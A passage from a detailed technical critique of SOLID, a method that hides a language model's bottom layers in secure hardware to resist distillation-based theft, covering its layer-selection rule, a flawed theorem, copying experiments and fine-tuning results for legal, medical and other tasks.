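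Phi-2 is a harder case for the rule. Its fully hidden score is 11.32, so the threshold is 10.75. Huang and colleagues report that SOLID chose the bottom two layers, but those scored only 10.07, or 89 percent of the fully hidden value. None of the larger sets they tested reached the threshold either:

| Bottom layers hidden in Phi-2 | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.07 |
| 4 | 10.13 |
| 8 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 10.14 |
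| 16 | 9.82 |
| All 32 | 11.32 |

Following the rule strictly would probably have meant hiding more than half of Phi-2's layers. That would have been bad for users, because fine-tuning Phi-2 with that many layers hidden made it worse at maths. Hiding two layers was more sensible, but it doesn't follow from the stated rule. It also narrowly misses the original aim, which allowed a distillation ratio up to 5 percent higher than when everything is hidden. Copies of Phi-2 averaged 23.9 percent with two layers hidden and 22.4 percent with everything hidden. That is 7 percent higher, although such a small difference could be chance.

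For Phi-1.5, another small Microsoft model, one table gives a fully hidden score of 11.26 and another gives 9.33. SOLID's choice of two hidden layers scores 10.08, which passes only against the lower figure. Hiding a single layer would also have passed against that figure, with a score of 9.28.

Huang and colleagues found that changing the tolerance ε made little difference to protection. For Llama2-7B, this follows from the rule. Hiding one layer already passes at the strictest setting they tried, and SOLID can't hide less than one, so looser settings also hide one layer. A provider with a new model would be wise to narrow the options with the score, then run the actual attack on the few that remain.

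### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also use the mathematics of attention to argue for hiding the bottom of a model. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of the numbers that represent all the tokens. A function called softmax produces the weights, which are positive and add up to one for each receiving token.

The theorem is about a simplified model made only of attention layers. Let X be a table with one row of numbers for each token, and let S be the table of attention weights, in which row i holds the weights that token i gives to every token. Each layer then computes

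X + SX

Suppose a thief has every layer exactly right except one, which contains some random error. According to the theorem, there is a transition point at some fraction α* of the model's depth. If the flawed layer is below that point, the copy's output becomes identical for every token as the number of layers grows without limit. Such a copy is useless because its output is the same for the name of a drug as for the word "the". If the flawed layer is above that point, the tokens stay distinct for at least one model and one input.

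The proof splits each column of X into two parts, the sum over all tokens and the differences between tokens. In each layer, the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than one (Lemma 1), while the size of the sum exactly doubles (Lemma 2). The sum therefore outgrows the differences, and after enough layers the tokens all look the same. The transition point is α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β)). If β were 0.5, for example, it would be about 42 percent of the way up.

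#### An error in the proof

Lemma 2 is false in general. The sum of a column doubles for every X only if each column of S adds up to one, but softmax only makes the rows add up to one. A token's column adds up to more than one if many other tokens attend to that token, and to less than one if they ignore it.

A model with two tokens, represented by the numbers 1 and 0, is enough to show this. With suitable layer weights, the first token gives 0.75 of its attention to itself and 0.25 to the second. The second token's raw attention scores are equal because its number is 0, so it gives 0.5 to each token. The rows of S are then (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Each row adds up to one, but the columns add up to 1.25 and 0.75.

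The first token's new number is 1 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.75. The second token's is 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The sum rises from 1 to 2.25, but Lemma 2 requires it to be 2.

The mistake comes from assuming that the eigenvectors of S (columns of numbers that S only stretches or shrinks) are perpendicular to one another. The proof of Lemma 1 makes the same assumption. The eigenvectors are perpendicular if S is symmetric, meaning that each token gives every other token as much attention as it gets back, but attention in language models isn't symmetric.

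#### The original model collapses too

Even if the lemmas were correct, a more serious problem would remain, because they don't depend on the thief having made an error. They apply equally to the original model, so its tokens would also become identical in the limit, except for special inputs whose columns add up to exactly zero.

The two-token example shows how this happens. Suppose every layer has the same weights as the first, and nobody has hidden or changed anything.

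| Layers passed | First token | Second token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 4.15 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 10.57 | 9.09 | 1.48 |

The difference levels off at about 1.5 while the numbers keep roughly doubling. After four layers, the second token's number is 86 percent of the first's, and with more layers it gets close to 100 percent.

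The collapse doesn't depend on the faulty lemma either. Dividing every layer's output by two leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged, and each layer then replaces every token with a weighted average of all of them. If the averaging weights never get too close to zero, repeated averaging brings the tokens together. This happens whether or not a layer is hidden, and regardless of which one.

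So the theorem can't explain why a copy with a flawed bottom layer fails while the original works, since both fail in the simplified model. Real language models avoid this failure partly because, besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part that processes every token separately and can keep the tokens distinct. In Llama2-7B, this part holds about two-thirds of each layer's weights. Real models also have a limited number of layers, such as 32 or 80.

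The theorem is also too strong because it applies to random errors of any size. It implies that a copy wrong only in the tenth decimal place of one bottom layer would be as useless as one with a completely random layer, which is implausible for a real model.

#### What remains of the argument

The theorem does point to a reasonable hypothesis. An error near the bottom passes through more layers than an error near the top, and each of those layers may make it larger. This is a good reason to try hiding the bottom first, and the measurements support it. Huang and colleagues replaced one layer of Llama2-7B at a time with a random one and recorded the loss:

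| Layer replaced in Llama2-7B | Loss before any training |
|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 11.11 |
| 17 | 10.42 |
| 25 | 6.14 |
| 31 | 3.06 |

The damage is greatest at the bottom and almost as great halfway up. The theorem can't be used to predict where the transition comes in a real model, because nobody has measured β for one. In attacks on real models, Huang and colleagues placed it at the 24th of Mistral-7B's 32 layers but within the bottom two layers of Phi-1.5, so a provider would have to find it by experiment for each model.

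### Does hiding the bottom cost users more than hiding the top?

Hiding a bottom layer could limit users' fine-tuning more than hiding a top layer, even if it protects the model better from theft. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama2-70B by freezing either the bottom two or the top two of its 80 layers and fine-tuning the rest for six kinds of task.

| Task | Bottom two hidden | Top two hidden |
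|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40 | 62.53 |
| Code | 43.99 | 42.36 |
| Medicine | 62.73 | 62.72 |
| Law | 93.85 | 93.91 |
| Finance | 87.51 | 87.90 |
| Following instructions (out of 10) | 7.46 | 7.46 |

The scores are nearly equal whether the bottom or the top layers are hidden. The largest gap is 1.63 points in code, in favour of hiding the bottom, and it could easily be chance because one of the two coding tests has only 164 problems. Both versions learned from fine-tuning, scoring well above the untuned model in all five specialist fields. But hiding the bottom two layers protected the model much better. Copies reached about 22 percent of the original's performance, compared with 75 percent when the top two were hidden.

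The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of Llama2-70B's parameters that SOLID hides, with 1.25 percent in the text and 2.5 percent in a table. Two of the model's 80 layers is 2.5 percent, and SOLID's customisation scores for this model are identical to those in the middle column above, which confirms that it hid two layers.

Hiding the bottom layers also avoids releasing gradients from the secure area. Since the scores are about the same, hiding the bottom layers is the better choice for both the hospital and the provider.

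That conclusion may not hold when a larger share of the layers is hidden. With only two of 80 layers frozen, the other 78 have plenty of capacity to compensate, wherever the two are. In the *DiaBlo* experiments, training the bottom layers of Llama3-8B was far more useful for maths than training the top ones, so users of such a model would lose more if a large hidden block were at the bottom than if it were at the top. This effect would be easier to detect in the 7-billion-parameter models, where each layer is a larger share of the whole, but Huang and colleagues reported no comparison of bottom and top placement for customising them.

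## How well do a few hidden layers prevent copying?

Huang and colleagues tested SOLID by trying to copy the models it protected. They used five models with public weights (Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5) but treated the hidden layers as secret. The main test was the distillation attack described earlier, with about 51,000 prompts. Half came from the training material for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the other half were everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection.

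They then scored the copies and the originals on 16 benchmarks of common sense, reading, factual knowledge, code, maths and general ability. These are the average distillation ratios for four of the models:

| Model | SOLID (%) | Everything hidden (%) | Only the last layer hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9 | 22.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3 | 25.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 22.8 | 73.7 |
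| Phi-2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 88.9 |

SOLID hid two layers of Llama2-70B and Phi-2 and one layer of each of the other two models. In this test, that prevented copying about as well as hiding the whole model, while hiding only the last layer did little to prevent it.

Huang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of copying on Llama2-70B. In one, the thief trains only the replacement layers and leaves the open ones alone, and SOLID's ratio was 22.6 percent. In the other, the thief trains the replacement layers to reproduce the numbers that the hidden layers pass up to the open ones, and SOLID's ratio was 22.4 percent. The second failure is surprising, because this thief can see the hidden layers' inputs and outputs and has only two layers to imitate. Even two layers may be hard to imitate closely enough, or the attempt may have been weak, and we can't tell which from the low score.

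### Why 22 percent means almost nothing was copied

The copies had learned almost nothing. Their distillation ratio was still 22 percent because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores about 50 percent. The original Llama2-70B scored 80.69 percent on it, and the copy made with everything hidden scored 50.82. Dividing 50.82 by 80.69 gives a distillation ratio of 63 percent.

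The copy of the SOLID-protected Llama2-70B shows the same pattern:

| Test | Possible answers | Original (%) | Copy (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 80.69 | 50.49 | 62.6 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 4 | 82.15 | 25.77 | 31.4 |
| MMLU | 4 | 63.09 | 23.22 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Open | 73.47 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Open | 53.15 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
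| HumanEval (code) | Open | 25.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

A copy that guessed on every multiple-choice test and scored zero on the rest would average about 23 percent. SOLID's copy scored slightly lower, mainly because it got only 38 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions. About 38 percent of the correct answers there are "no", so the copy probably answered "no" nearly every time.

Guessing raises the ratio more when the original model is weaker, because the same number of points from guessing is a larger share of its score. For Llama2-7B, guessing alone would give a ratio of about 26 percent. So although SOLID's ratio is higher on this smaller model, at 25.3 percent, that doesn't mean the model leaked more.

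Accounting for guessing also changes the figures for hiding only the last layer. On Llama2-70B, a ratio of 77.9 percent puts the copy about 71 percent of the way from guessing to the original's performance. The copy almost matched the original on common sense and MMLU, but reached only 40 percent of the original's score on one test of factual knowledge and 59 percent on code.

#### Two kinds of average

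Huang and colleagues calculate the average ratio in two ways, and the results aren't comparable. For example, the original might score 80 on a two-choice test and 20 on a maths test, while the copy scores 50 and 0. The copy's scores are then 62.5 percent and zero percent of the original's, which average 31 percent. But if we average the scores first, the copy has 25 and the original has 50, a ratio of 50 percent. The second method gives more weight to tests on which the original scores highly, and those are often the tests where guessing earns points.

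For the same copies of Llama2-7B, the first method gives 25.0 percent and the second gives 30.8 percent. The figures so far use the first method. The experiments on where to hide a layer use the second, so their results are comparable only with each other.

### More data for the thief

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama2-7B with up to 500,000 training examples, adding medical questions, online discussions, maths problems and answers from OpenAI's models.

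| Training examples | SOLID (%) | Only the last layer hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 25.3 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 25.3 | 89.1 |
| 200,000 | 25.2 | 91.3 |
| 300,000 | 25.5 | 94.5 |
| 500,000 | 25.8 | 96.9 |

With ten times as much data, the thief could copy almost everything when only the last layer was hidden. Against SOLID, the extra data raised the ratio by half a point, which left it at the level of guessing. The copy's MMLU score rose from 24.3 to 26.4 percent, but always choosing the same letter can score about that much. Its maths score stayed at zero, even though the largest training set included 20,000 maths problems.

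This is good evidence that a modest increase in data doesn't make this particular attack work. But 500,000 examples of up to 512 tokens come to at most 256 million tokens, and Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, nearly 8,000 times as many.

The small amount of data also makes the comparison with a fully hidden model less reassuring. In that test, the thief has to build a language model from random weights with a tiny fraction of the usual training text, which would fail whatever the provider did. A real thief would probably start from a model that already works. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies copying closed models through their outputs, has the thief train a Llama model because in realistic attacks the original and the thief's model come from different families. SOLID's tests therefore show whether the open layers help a thief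 who has no other model, but not how much a thief could gain by training a different model on the protected model's answers, which hiding layers doesn't prevent.

The same paper found that a defence can seem to work straight after distillation but fail once the thief trains the copy further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Those defences hid a model's reasoning, so the result may not apply to hiding layers. But Huang and colleagues measured their copies straight after distillation, so they wouldn't have detected a similar effect.

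### Choosing the wrong layer

How much protection a hidden layer gives depends on where it is, and the pattern differs from model to model. This table shows the ratios when Huang and colleagues hid a single layer of two models with 32 layers each:

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 28.8 |
| 21 | 51.0 | 29.8 |
| 25 | 68.9 | 42.1 |
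| 29 | 80.3 | 48.6 |
| 31 | 86.2 | 64.1 |
| Everything | 31.4 | 26.1 |

Huang and colleagues put the transition around layer 14 in Llama2-7B and layer 24 in Mistral-7B. Hiding one layer before the transition prevented copying nearly as well as hiding the whole model.

The Phi models leave much less room for error in choosing which layers to hide. With the bottom two layers of Phi-2 hidden, the ratio was 29 percent, but with the next two hidden instead, it was 56 percent. For Phi-1.5, the ratios were 35 and 56 percent. SOLID starts from the bottom, so it would choose the right pair in both models, but nobody has explained why the protection disappears so quickly above those layers.

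How much of the model is hidden matters as much as which part. When Huang and colleagues hid about four-fifths of the bottom layer of Llama2-7B, the copy reached 55 percent of the original's performance. When they hid the whole layer, it reached only 29 percent. A provider that hid slightly less to save secure memory could therefore lose most of the protection.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) found similar irregularities in small image-recognition models. They hid layers of the AlexNet model, starting from the output end, until copying was no easier than with everything hidden. This required hiding the entire model for two sets of pictures, but only the layers that did 39 percent of the computation for two others. They concluded that there was no systematic way to determine how much to hide without running the attack.

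#### Small models

SOLID chooses which layers to hide using the model's loss before the thief trains it. This method failed on OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from Meta. Huang and colleagues hid pairs of layers at different depths, and the copies reached 81 to 91 percent of the original's performance. Hiding the pair that the method scored highest should have given the best protection but gave the worst. Hiding a pair near the middle worked best, and hiding the bottom pair let the copy reach 89 percent.

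These ratios overstate how much the copies recovered, because OPT-350M is barely better than guessing on several of the tests. Even with everything hidden, its copy had a ratio of 61 percent. If we count that as zero, the copy made with the bottom pair hidden recovered about 71 percent of what could be recovered, and the copy made with the middle pair hidden recovered about half.

SOLID's rule would not have stopped at the bottom pair, because that pair's score of 5.92 was far below the threshold of 10.35. Few providers would go to this trouble for such a weak model. But the failure shows that the score can be unrelated to the outcome of an attack, and a provider can't tell from the score alone when that is the case.

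### A thief with a related public model

All of the SOLID attacks start the hidden layers from random values. This is realistic if the provider trained its model from scratch and never published a related model. But many companies make specialist models by fine-tuning a public one. A thief who knows which public model a company used can replace the hidden layers with that model's layers, which may be very close to the secret ones.

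Llama2-7B-chat, which Huang and colleagues attacked, is an example. Meta made it by fine-tuning the basic Llama 2 model, which is also public. If the chat version were secret, a thief could replace its missing bottom layer with the one from the basic version. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, and their ratio of 25 percent doesn't measure how well it would work.

Zhang and colleagues tested a thief of this kind on image-recognition models. The owner had fine-tuned a public model on private data, and the thief started from the same public model and copied in any layers that were not hidden. The thief could also send the protected model queries amounting to less than 1 percent of its training data. The copies were on average 4.03 times as accurate with the first four layers hidden as with everything hidden, compared with 4.28 times as accurate with nothing hidden, so hiding those four layers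 achieved very little.

One of the models, ResNet18, sorted pictures into ten categories. The thief's copy was right 93.9 percent of the time with the first four layers hidden, compared with 95.9 percent with nothing hidden and 19.9 percent with everything hidden. Some of the schemes that failed in these tests, including DarkneTZ, had looked effective in earlier experiments where the thief had no public model to start from.

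*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, offers an explanation. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model, so the unprotected layers also contain some of the secret information. *TEESlice* instead leaves the public model unchanged and keeps every privately trained addition in the secure area. This works for a company whose only secret is what it added to a public model, but it doesn't help a provider whose whole model is secret.

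These results come from small image models, and hiding layers might work better in a large language model. Still, security researchers now commonly assume that the thief has a related public model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider fine-tuned a public language model and that the thief can identify which one. Zhuotao Liu worked on both this paper and SOLID.

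### Copying a single skill

Someone who stole the hospital's system might want it only to answer medical questions, not to serve as a general-purpose model, and might already have thousands of examples to train it on.

There appears to be no published replication of SOLID's copying tests, but Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, ran a similar experiment on single skills. Their thief takes the open layers, rebuilds the missing ones and trains the result on labelled examples of one task, without using the protected model's answers. They tested four models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. For Llama3-8B, the copies scored as follows:

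| Test | Nothing hidden (%) | First layer hidden (%) | Last layer hidden (%) | About half the model hidden (%) | Everything hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 53.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Spider (database queries) | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.9 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 |

With the first layer hidden, the copy scored 89 to 96 percent as high as it would have with nothing hidden. On every test except SQuAD, it also beat the original model, which had no training on the task. Across all four models, hiding the first layer gave no better protection than hiding the last. Only hiding about half the model brought the copies' scores down close to what they were with everything hidden.

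This is hard to reconcile with SOLID's results. Both studies hid the bottom layer of a Llama model of similar size, yet SOLID's copies scored zero on GSM8K and Li and colleagues' copies scored 47.8 percent. The training data must explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues trained their copies on the same kind of problem they tested. But half the prompts in SOLID's main attack were MMLU-style questions, and its copies still did no better than guessing on MMLU. The models also came from different generations, and a different training procedure could have made one attack much stronger than the other. Li and colleagues reported their best runs, as a thief would keep the best copy, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged three runs for the smaller models.

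The *CoreGuard* results also need some caution. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, which scrambles weights instead of hiding whole layers, so they had an interest in showing that simpler methods fail. Their baseline with everything hidden is also very weak. It scored only 10.5 percent on PubMedQA, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 percent. Even measured from 33 percent, the copy with the first layer hidden kept about 90 percent of the available improvement.

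This is more worrying for a provider than anything in SOLID's own tests. It suggests that hiding one layer can prevent a thief from recovering a model's general abilities but still leave enough of the model exposed to build a good specialist model. Running both attacks on the same model, with the same layer hidden, would test this.

Neither study compared its copies with a freely downloadable model trained on the same examples, and the value of the theft depends on that comparison. If a thief could reach 70 percent on PubMedQA by fine-tuning such a model, stealing the open layers of Llama3-8B would gain them only two and a half points.

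## How close do partly protected models come in law, medicine and other fields?

Protecting a model from theft is worthwhile only if paying customers can still adapt it, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five models for six kinds of work, once with every layer open and once with SOLID's hidden layers frozen. As in the copying tests, SOLID hid one or two layers of each model.

| Field | Training data | Training examples | Test | Solved examples in each prompt |
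|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | LegalBench | 90,000 | Ten LegalBench tasks | 0 |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | 183,000 | Two medical subjects from MMLU | 5 |
| Finance | FinGPT | 204,000 | FPB | 0 |
| Maths | MathInstruct | 262,000 | GSM8K | 8 |
| Code | CodeFeedback, CodeAlpaca | 176,000 | HumanEval, MBPP | 0 and 1 |
| Following instructions | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | MT-Bench | – |

LegalBench consists of short legal tasks, and MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The Financial PhraseBank (FPB) tests whether a model can label sentences from the financial news as positive, negative or neutral. HumanEval and MBPP test whether it can write short Python programs. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies to open-ended questions out of 10.

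These are the results, in percent except for the last column:

| Model | Version | Law | Medicine | Finance | Maths | Code | Instructions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | Untuned | 79.63 | 53.68 | 55.63 | 53.15 | 24.90 | 7.19 |
| | Partly protected | 93.85 | 62.73 | 87.51 | 62.40 | 43.99 | 7.46 |
| | Fully open | 94.17 | 63.40 | 88.22 | 64.06 | 44.58 | 7.42 |
| Llama2-7B | Untuned | 51.80 | 36.91 | 38.71 | 20.24 | 13.75 | 6.51 |
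| | Partly protected | 90.84 | 46.52 | 81.95 | 28.96 | 21.37 | 6.63 |
| | Fully open | 90.49 | 47.60 | 84.09 | 29.34 | 21.27 | 6.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Untuned | 50.47 | 61.50 | 37.39 | 38.21 | 33.83 | 3.20 |
| | Partly protected | 84.94 | 66.78 | 86.19 | 46.10 | 43.16 | 3.87 |
| | Fully open | 88.13 | 66.47 | 84.91 | 45.26 | 46.08 | 3.78 |
| Phi-2 | Untuned | 56.46 | 43.13 | 54.07 | 57.77 | 47.59 | 5.22 |
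| | Partly protected | 57.11 | 45.85 | 56.26 | 59.59 | 47.79 | 5.26 |
| | Fully open | 57.19 | 45.93 | 56.68 | 59.60 | 48.40 | 5.27 |
| Phi-1.5 | Untuned | 52.18 | 30.78 | 34.60 | 30.33 | 35.09 | 3.24 |
| | Partly protected | 52.26 | 33.14 | 39.60 | 33.66 | 37.10 | 3.87 |
| | Fully open | 52.34 | 33.23 | 39.90 | 34.49 | 37.45 | 3.68 |

Hiding two layers of Llama2-70B lowered the user's fine-tuned scores by 0.32 points in law, 0.67 in medicine, 0.71 in finance, 1.66 in maths and 0.59 in code. These losses are small compared with the gains from fine-tuning the open model, which ranged from 9.72 points (medicine) to 32.59 points (finance).

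We can learn little from the scores for following instructions. Fine-tuning raised the open Llama2-70B's score only from 7.19 to 7.42, perhaps because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. The protected version scored 7.46. In four of the five models, the protected version did at least as well as the open one, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise in GPT-4's grading.

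### How much of the improvement survives

Huang and colleagues conclude that SOLID matches full-parameter fine-tuning, with differences "within 4%". That is true in percentage points, since the largest gap in the five specialist fields is 3.19 points, for Mistral-7B in law. But in relative terms, the protected Mistral-7B scored 6.3 percent lower than the open one in code.

The bigger problem is that two final scores can be close even if fine-tuning did nothing. The untuned Phi-2 scores within 3 points of the fully open, fine-tuned Phi-2 in all five fields. A provider that banned fine-tuning altogether would therefore meet the "within 4%" standard for this model.

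Gain retained avoids this problem. If U is the untuned score, and P and O are the fine-tuned scores of the partly protected and fully open models, then

gain retained = (P − U) / (O − U)

For Llama2-70B in law, the partly protected model keeps (93.85 − 79.63) / (94.17 − 79.63) = 14.22 / 14.54, or 98 percent, of the gain from fine-tuning. In maths it keeps 9.25 / 10.91, or 85 percent. Although the maths scores are only 1.66 points apart, the user loses about a seventh of what fine-tuning would have added.

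| Model | Law (%) | Medicine (%) | Finance (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 98 | 93 | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Llama2-7B | 101 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 106 | 103 | 112 | 76 |
| Phi-2 | 89 | 97 | 84 | 99 | 25 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50 | 96 | 94 | 80 | 85 |

A figure above 100 means the protected model scored higher than the open one. Freezing a layer could occasionally help by stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely, but chance is a simpler explanation.

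Gain retained is unreliable when fine-tuning produced little gain. The 50 percent for Phi-1.5 in law is half of a 0.16-point improvement, and the 25 percent for Phi-2 in code is a quarter of a 0.81-point improvement, so a provider can't conclude anything from either. The figures for the three larger models are more useful because fine-tuning improved each of them by at least about 5 points in every field.

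### How precise are these figures?

The medical test is fairly small. It consists of MMLU's questions on anatomy and professional medicine, and the standard test sets have 135 and 272 questions, or 407 in all. If a model would get a fraction p of all such questions right, the standard error of its score on n of them is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the fine-tuned Llama2-70B, p is about 0.63, so the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 407), or 2.4 points. Its score could easily have been almost 5 points higher or lower on a different set of 407 questions.

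The estimate of the gap between the protected and open versions is more precise than that, because both answered the same questions. A question affects the gap only if one version got it right and the other got it wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report how often that happened, but one question in ten is a reasonable guess for two versions of the same model. The standard error of the gap would then be √(0.1 / 407), or 1.6 points, and a gap of less than about 3 points could be due to chance.

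All five medical gaps between protected and open models are well below 3 points. The largest is 1.08 points, for Llama2-7B. The gap for Llama2-70B is 0.67 points, or about three questions. If the true gap for Llama2-70B could be 3 points higher or lower, the share of the gain it retains in medicine could be anywhere from about 60 percent to more than 100 percent. The best single estimate is 93 percent, but it is too imprecise for a hospital to rely on the second digit.

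The improvement from fine-tuning is clearer. Both Llama models gained about 10 points in medicine, more than the choice of questions could explain. Mistral-7B's gain of 4.97 points is probably real. The gains of 2.80 points for Phi-2 and 2.45 for Phi-1.5 might not be real, so their high percentages in medicine mean little.

Huang and colleagues could have reduced the uncertainty with little extra work by also using MMLU's tests on clinical knowledge, college medicine and medical genetics, which together would have more than doubled the number of questions.

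The maths test is larger, at 1,319 questions, but even the 85 percent for Llama2-70B is uncertain, because the gap of 1.66 points is only 22 questions. Suppose there were 132 questions, a tenth of the test, that only one version got right, 77 of them by the open version and 55 by the protected one. Tossing a coin 132 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 15. If the versions differed on more questions, a gap of 22 would be even more likely to arise by chance.

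The 76 percent for Mistral-7B in code could also be chance, because the gap is 2.92 points on tests with 164 and 500 problems. Mistral-7B's gap of 3.19 points in law is less likely to be chance, because the legal tasks contain several thousand examples. That gap is the strongest single result showing that hiding one layer can reduce the performance users get from fine-tuning.

These calculations cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

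#### Combining the results

The individual gaps are noisy, but together they suggest that hiding layers slightly lowers scores. The protected model scored lower in 20 of the 25 comparisons in the five specialist fields. If hiding layers made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split that uneven would happen about once in 250 times. The average loss is about half a point.

Averaging the three larger models gives steadier estimates for each field:

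| Field | Average gain, fully open (points) | Average gain, partly protected (points) | Gain retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 41.8 | 41.3 | 99 |
| Law | 30.3 | 29.2 | 97 |
| Maths | 9.0 | 8.6 | 96 |
| Medicine | 8.5 | 8.0 | 94 |
| Code | 13.1 | 12.0 | 91 |

On these tests, hiding one or two layers seems to leave users with more than nine-tenths of the benefit of fine-tuning. The ranking of the fields is much less certain, since Mistral-7B alone accounts for most of the loss in both law and code. The nine-tenths figure applies only to one or two hidden layers, as hiding five removed most of Llama2-7B's gain in maths.

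### What the fully open models represent

Huang and colleagues used full-parameter fine-tuning only for the two Phi models, although they describe all the fully open scores as results of that method. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, and Llama2-70B with QLoRA, with each original weight compressed to four bits. So for these three larger models, the comparison is between LoRA in every layer and LoRA in all but one or two layers.

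This is the relevant comparison for many customers, because few hospitals could afford to retrain all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. But a customer who can download the weights has that option, and it may improve results more than access to the hidden layers does. In the maths results that *DiaBlo* cites for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 5.9 points, nearly twice the largest gap between a protected and an open model in the results above.

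A customer of a protected model could also retrain every weight in the open layers. We don't know whether this would work as well as full fine-tuning of an open model.

The Phi models learned too little from fine-tuning for a useful comparison of partly protected and fully open models. Training on 90,000 legal examples raised the fully open Llama2-7B's score in law by 38.69 points, but raised Phi-2's by only 0.73 and Phi-1.5's by 0.16. In finance, Llama2-7B gained 45.38 points and Phi-2 gained 2.61.

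Full-parameter fine-tuning can make any change LoRA can, so it is hard to see why it would do so much worse on the same data. A fault in the training or scoring seems more likely than the Phi models' smaller size, since models of that size can normally learn to sort sentences into a few categories. Either way, nobody has shown that SOLID preserves the benefit of full-parameter fine-tuning in law, because the fine-tuning produced almost none.

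The training settings are another reason to doubt the comparison between protected and open models. Huang and colleagues give the learning rate for Llama2-70B as 0.0000015 in their text but 0.00015, a hundred times higher, in a table. The higher figure is more typical of QLoRA. For Mistral-7B they list 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate they used for Llama2-7B. If the open models could have learned much more, as Llama2-7B clearly could in maths, then the protected models have matched a low standard.

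### Problems with the baselines

Gain retained depends on the untuned score, which Huang and colleagues label "fully secure". This is the score of the original model, although the label suggests a model customised with all its weights hidden. For all five models, the "fully secure" maths score matches the one they list for the original in their copying experiments. The code scores of the two Llama models match as well. For example, the original Llama2-70B scored 25.00 percent on HumanEval and 24.80 percent on MBPP, which average to its "fully secure" code score of 24.90 percent.

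The untuned model is the right baseline for measuring the gain from fine-tuning. But it poorly represents what a customer would get from a provider that kept all its weights secret, because that provider could still run the fine-tuning itself. SOLID's lead over the "fully secure" model therefore shows only that fine-tuning is better than no fine-tuning.

For the other three models, the average of the two code tests differs slightly from the listed baseline: 34.14 against 33.83 for Mistral-7B, 35.69 against 35.09 for Phi-1.5, and 47.79 against 47.59 for Phi-2. The protected Phi-2 also scored 47.79 after fine-tuning, so if that is the correct baseline, the model gained nothing from 176,000 coding examples. The match may be a coincidence, and because the improvement in question is less than a point, it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

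Finance has a larger discrepancy. The untuned Llama2-70B scores 55.63 in one table and 37.54 in another, although the scores in the other five columns are the same in both. The lower figure is close to the untuned scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models, but that isn't enough to settle which figure is right.

The choice of baseline makes little difference to the share of the gain retained, which is 97.8 percent with the higher baseline and 98.6 percent with the lower one. The protected and open models are only 0.71 points apart, which is small compared with the open model's gain of 32.59 or 50.68 points. But the choice greatly changes how much fine-tuning appears to help, which matters to a bank deciding whether customisation is worth the trouble.

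### What the legal test measures

Fine-tuning raised the law scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models from about 50 percent to between 85 and 91 percent. The training data came from the same benchmark as the test, which is a reason to be cautious about gains this large.

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks with the help of lawyers and legal scholars. Huang and colleagues tested their models on ten of them:

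| What the model has to decide | Examples | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence from a US Supreme Court opinion defines a term | 1,345 | 41 |
| Whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other | 1,222 | 54 |
| How a Canadian tax case ended | 250 | 99 |
| Whether a clause extends a licence to the licensee's affiliates | 204 | 76 |
| Whether a post on a legal-advice forum raises a question of business law | 180 | 225 |
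| Whether some duties outlast a confidentiality agreement | 165 | 65 |
| Whether a party must explicitly identify information as confidential | 117 | 76 |
| Whether a piece of evidence is hearsay | 100 | 25 |
| Whether a confidentiality agreement is itself confidential | 90 | 74 |
| Whether a clause is of a named type | 88 | 48 |

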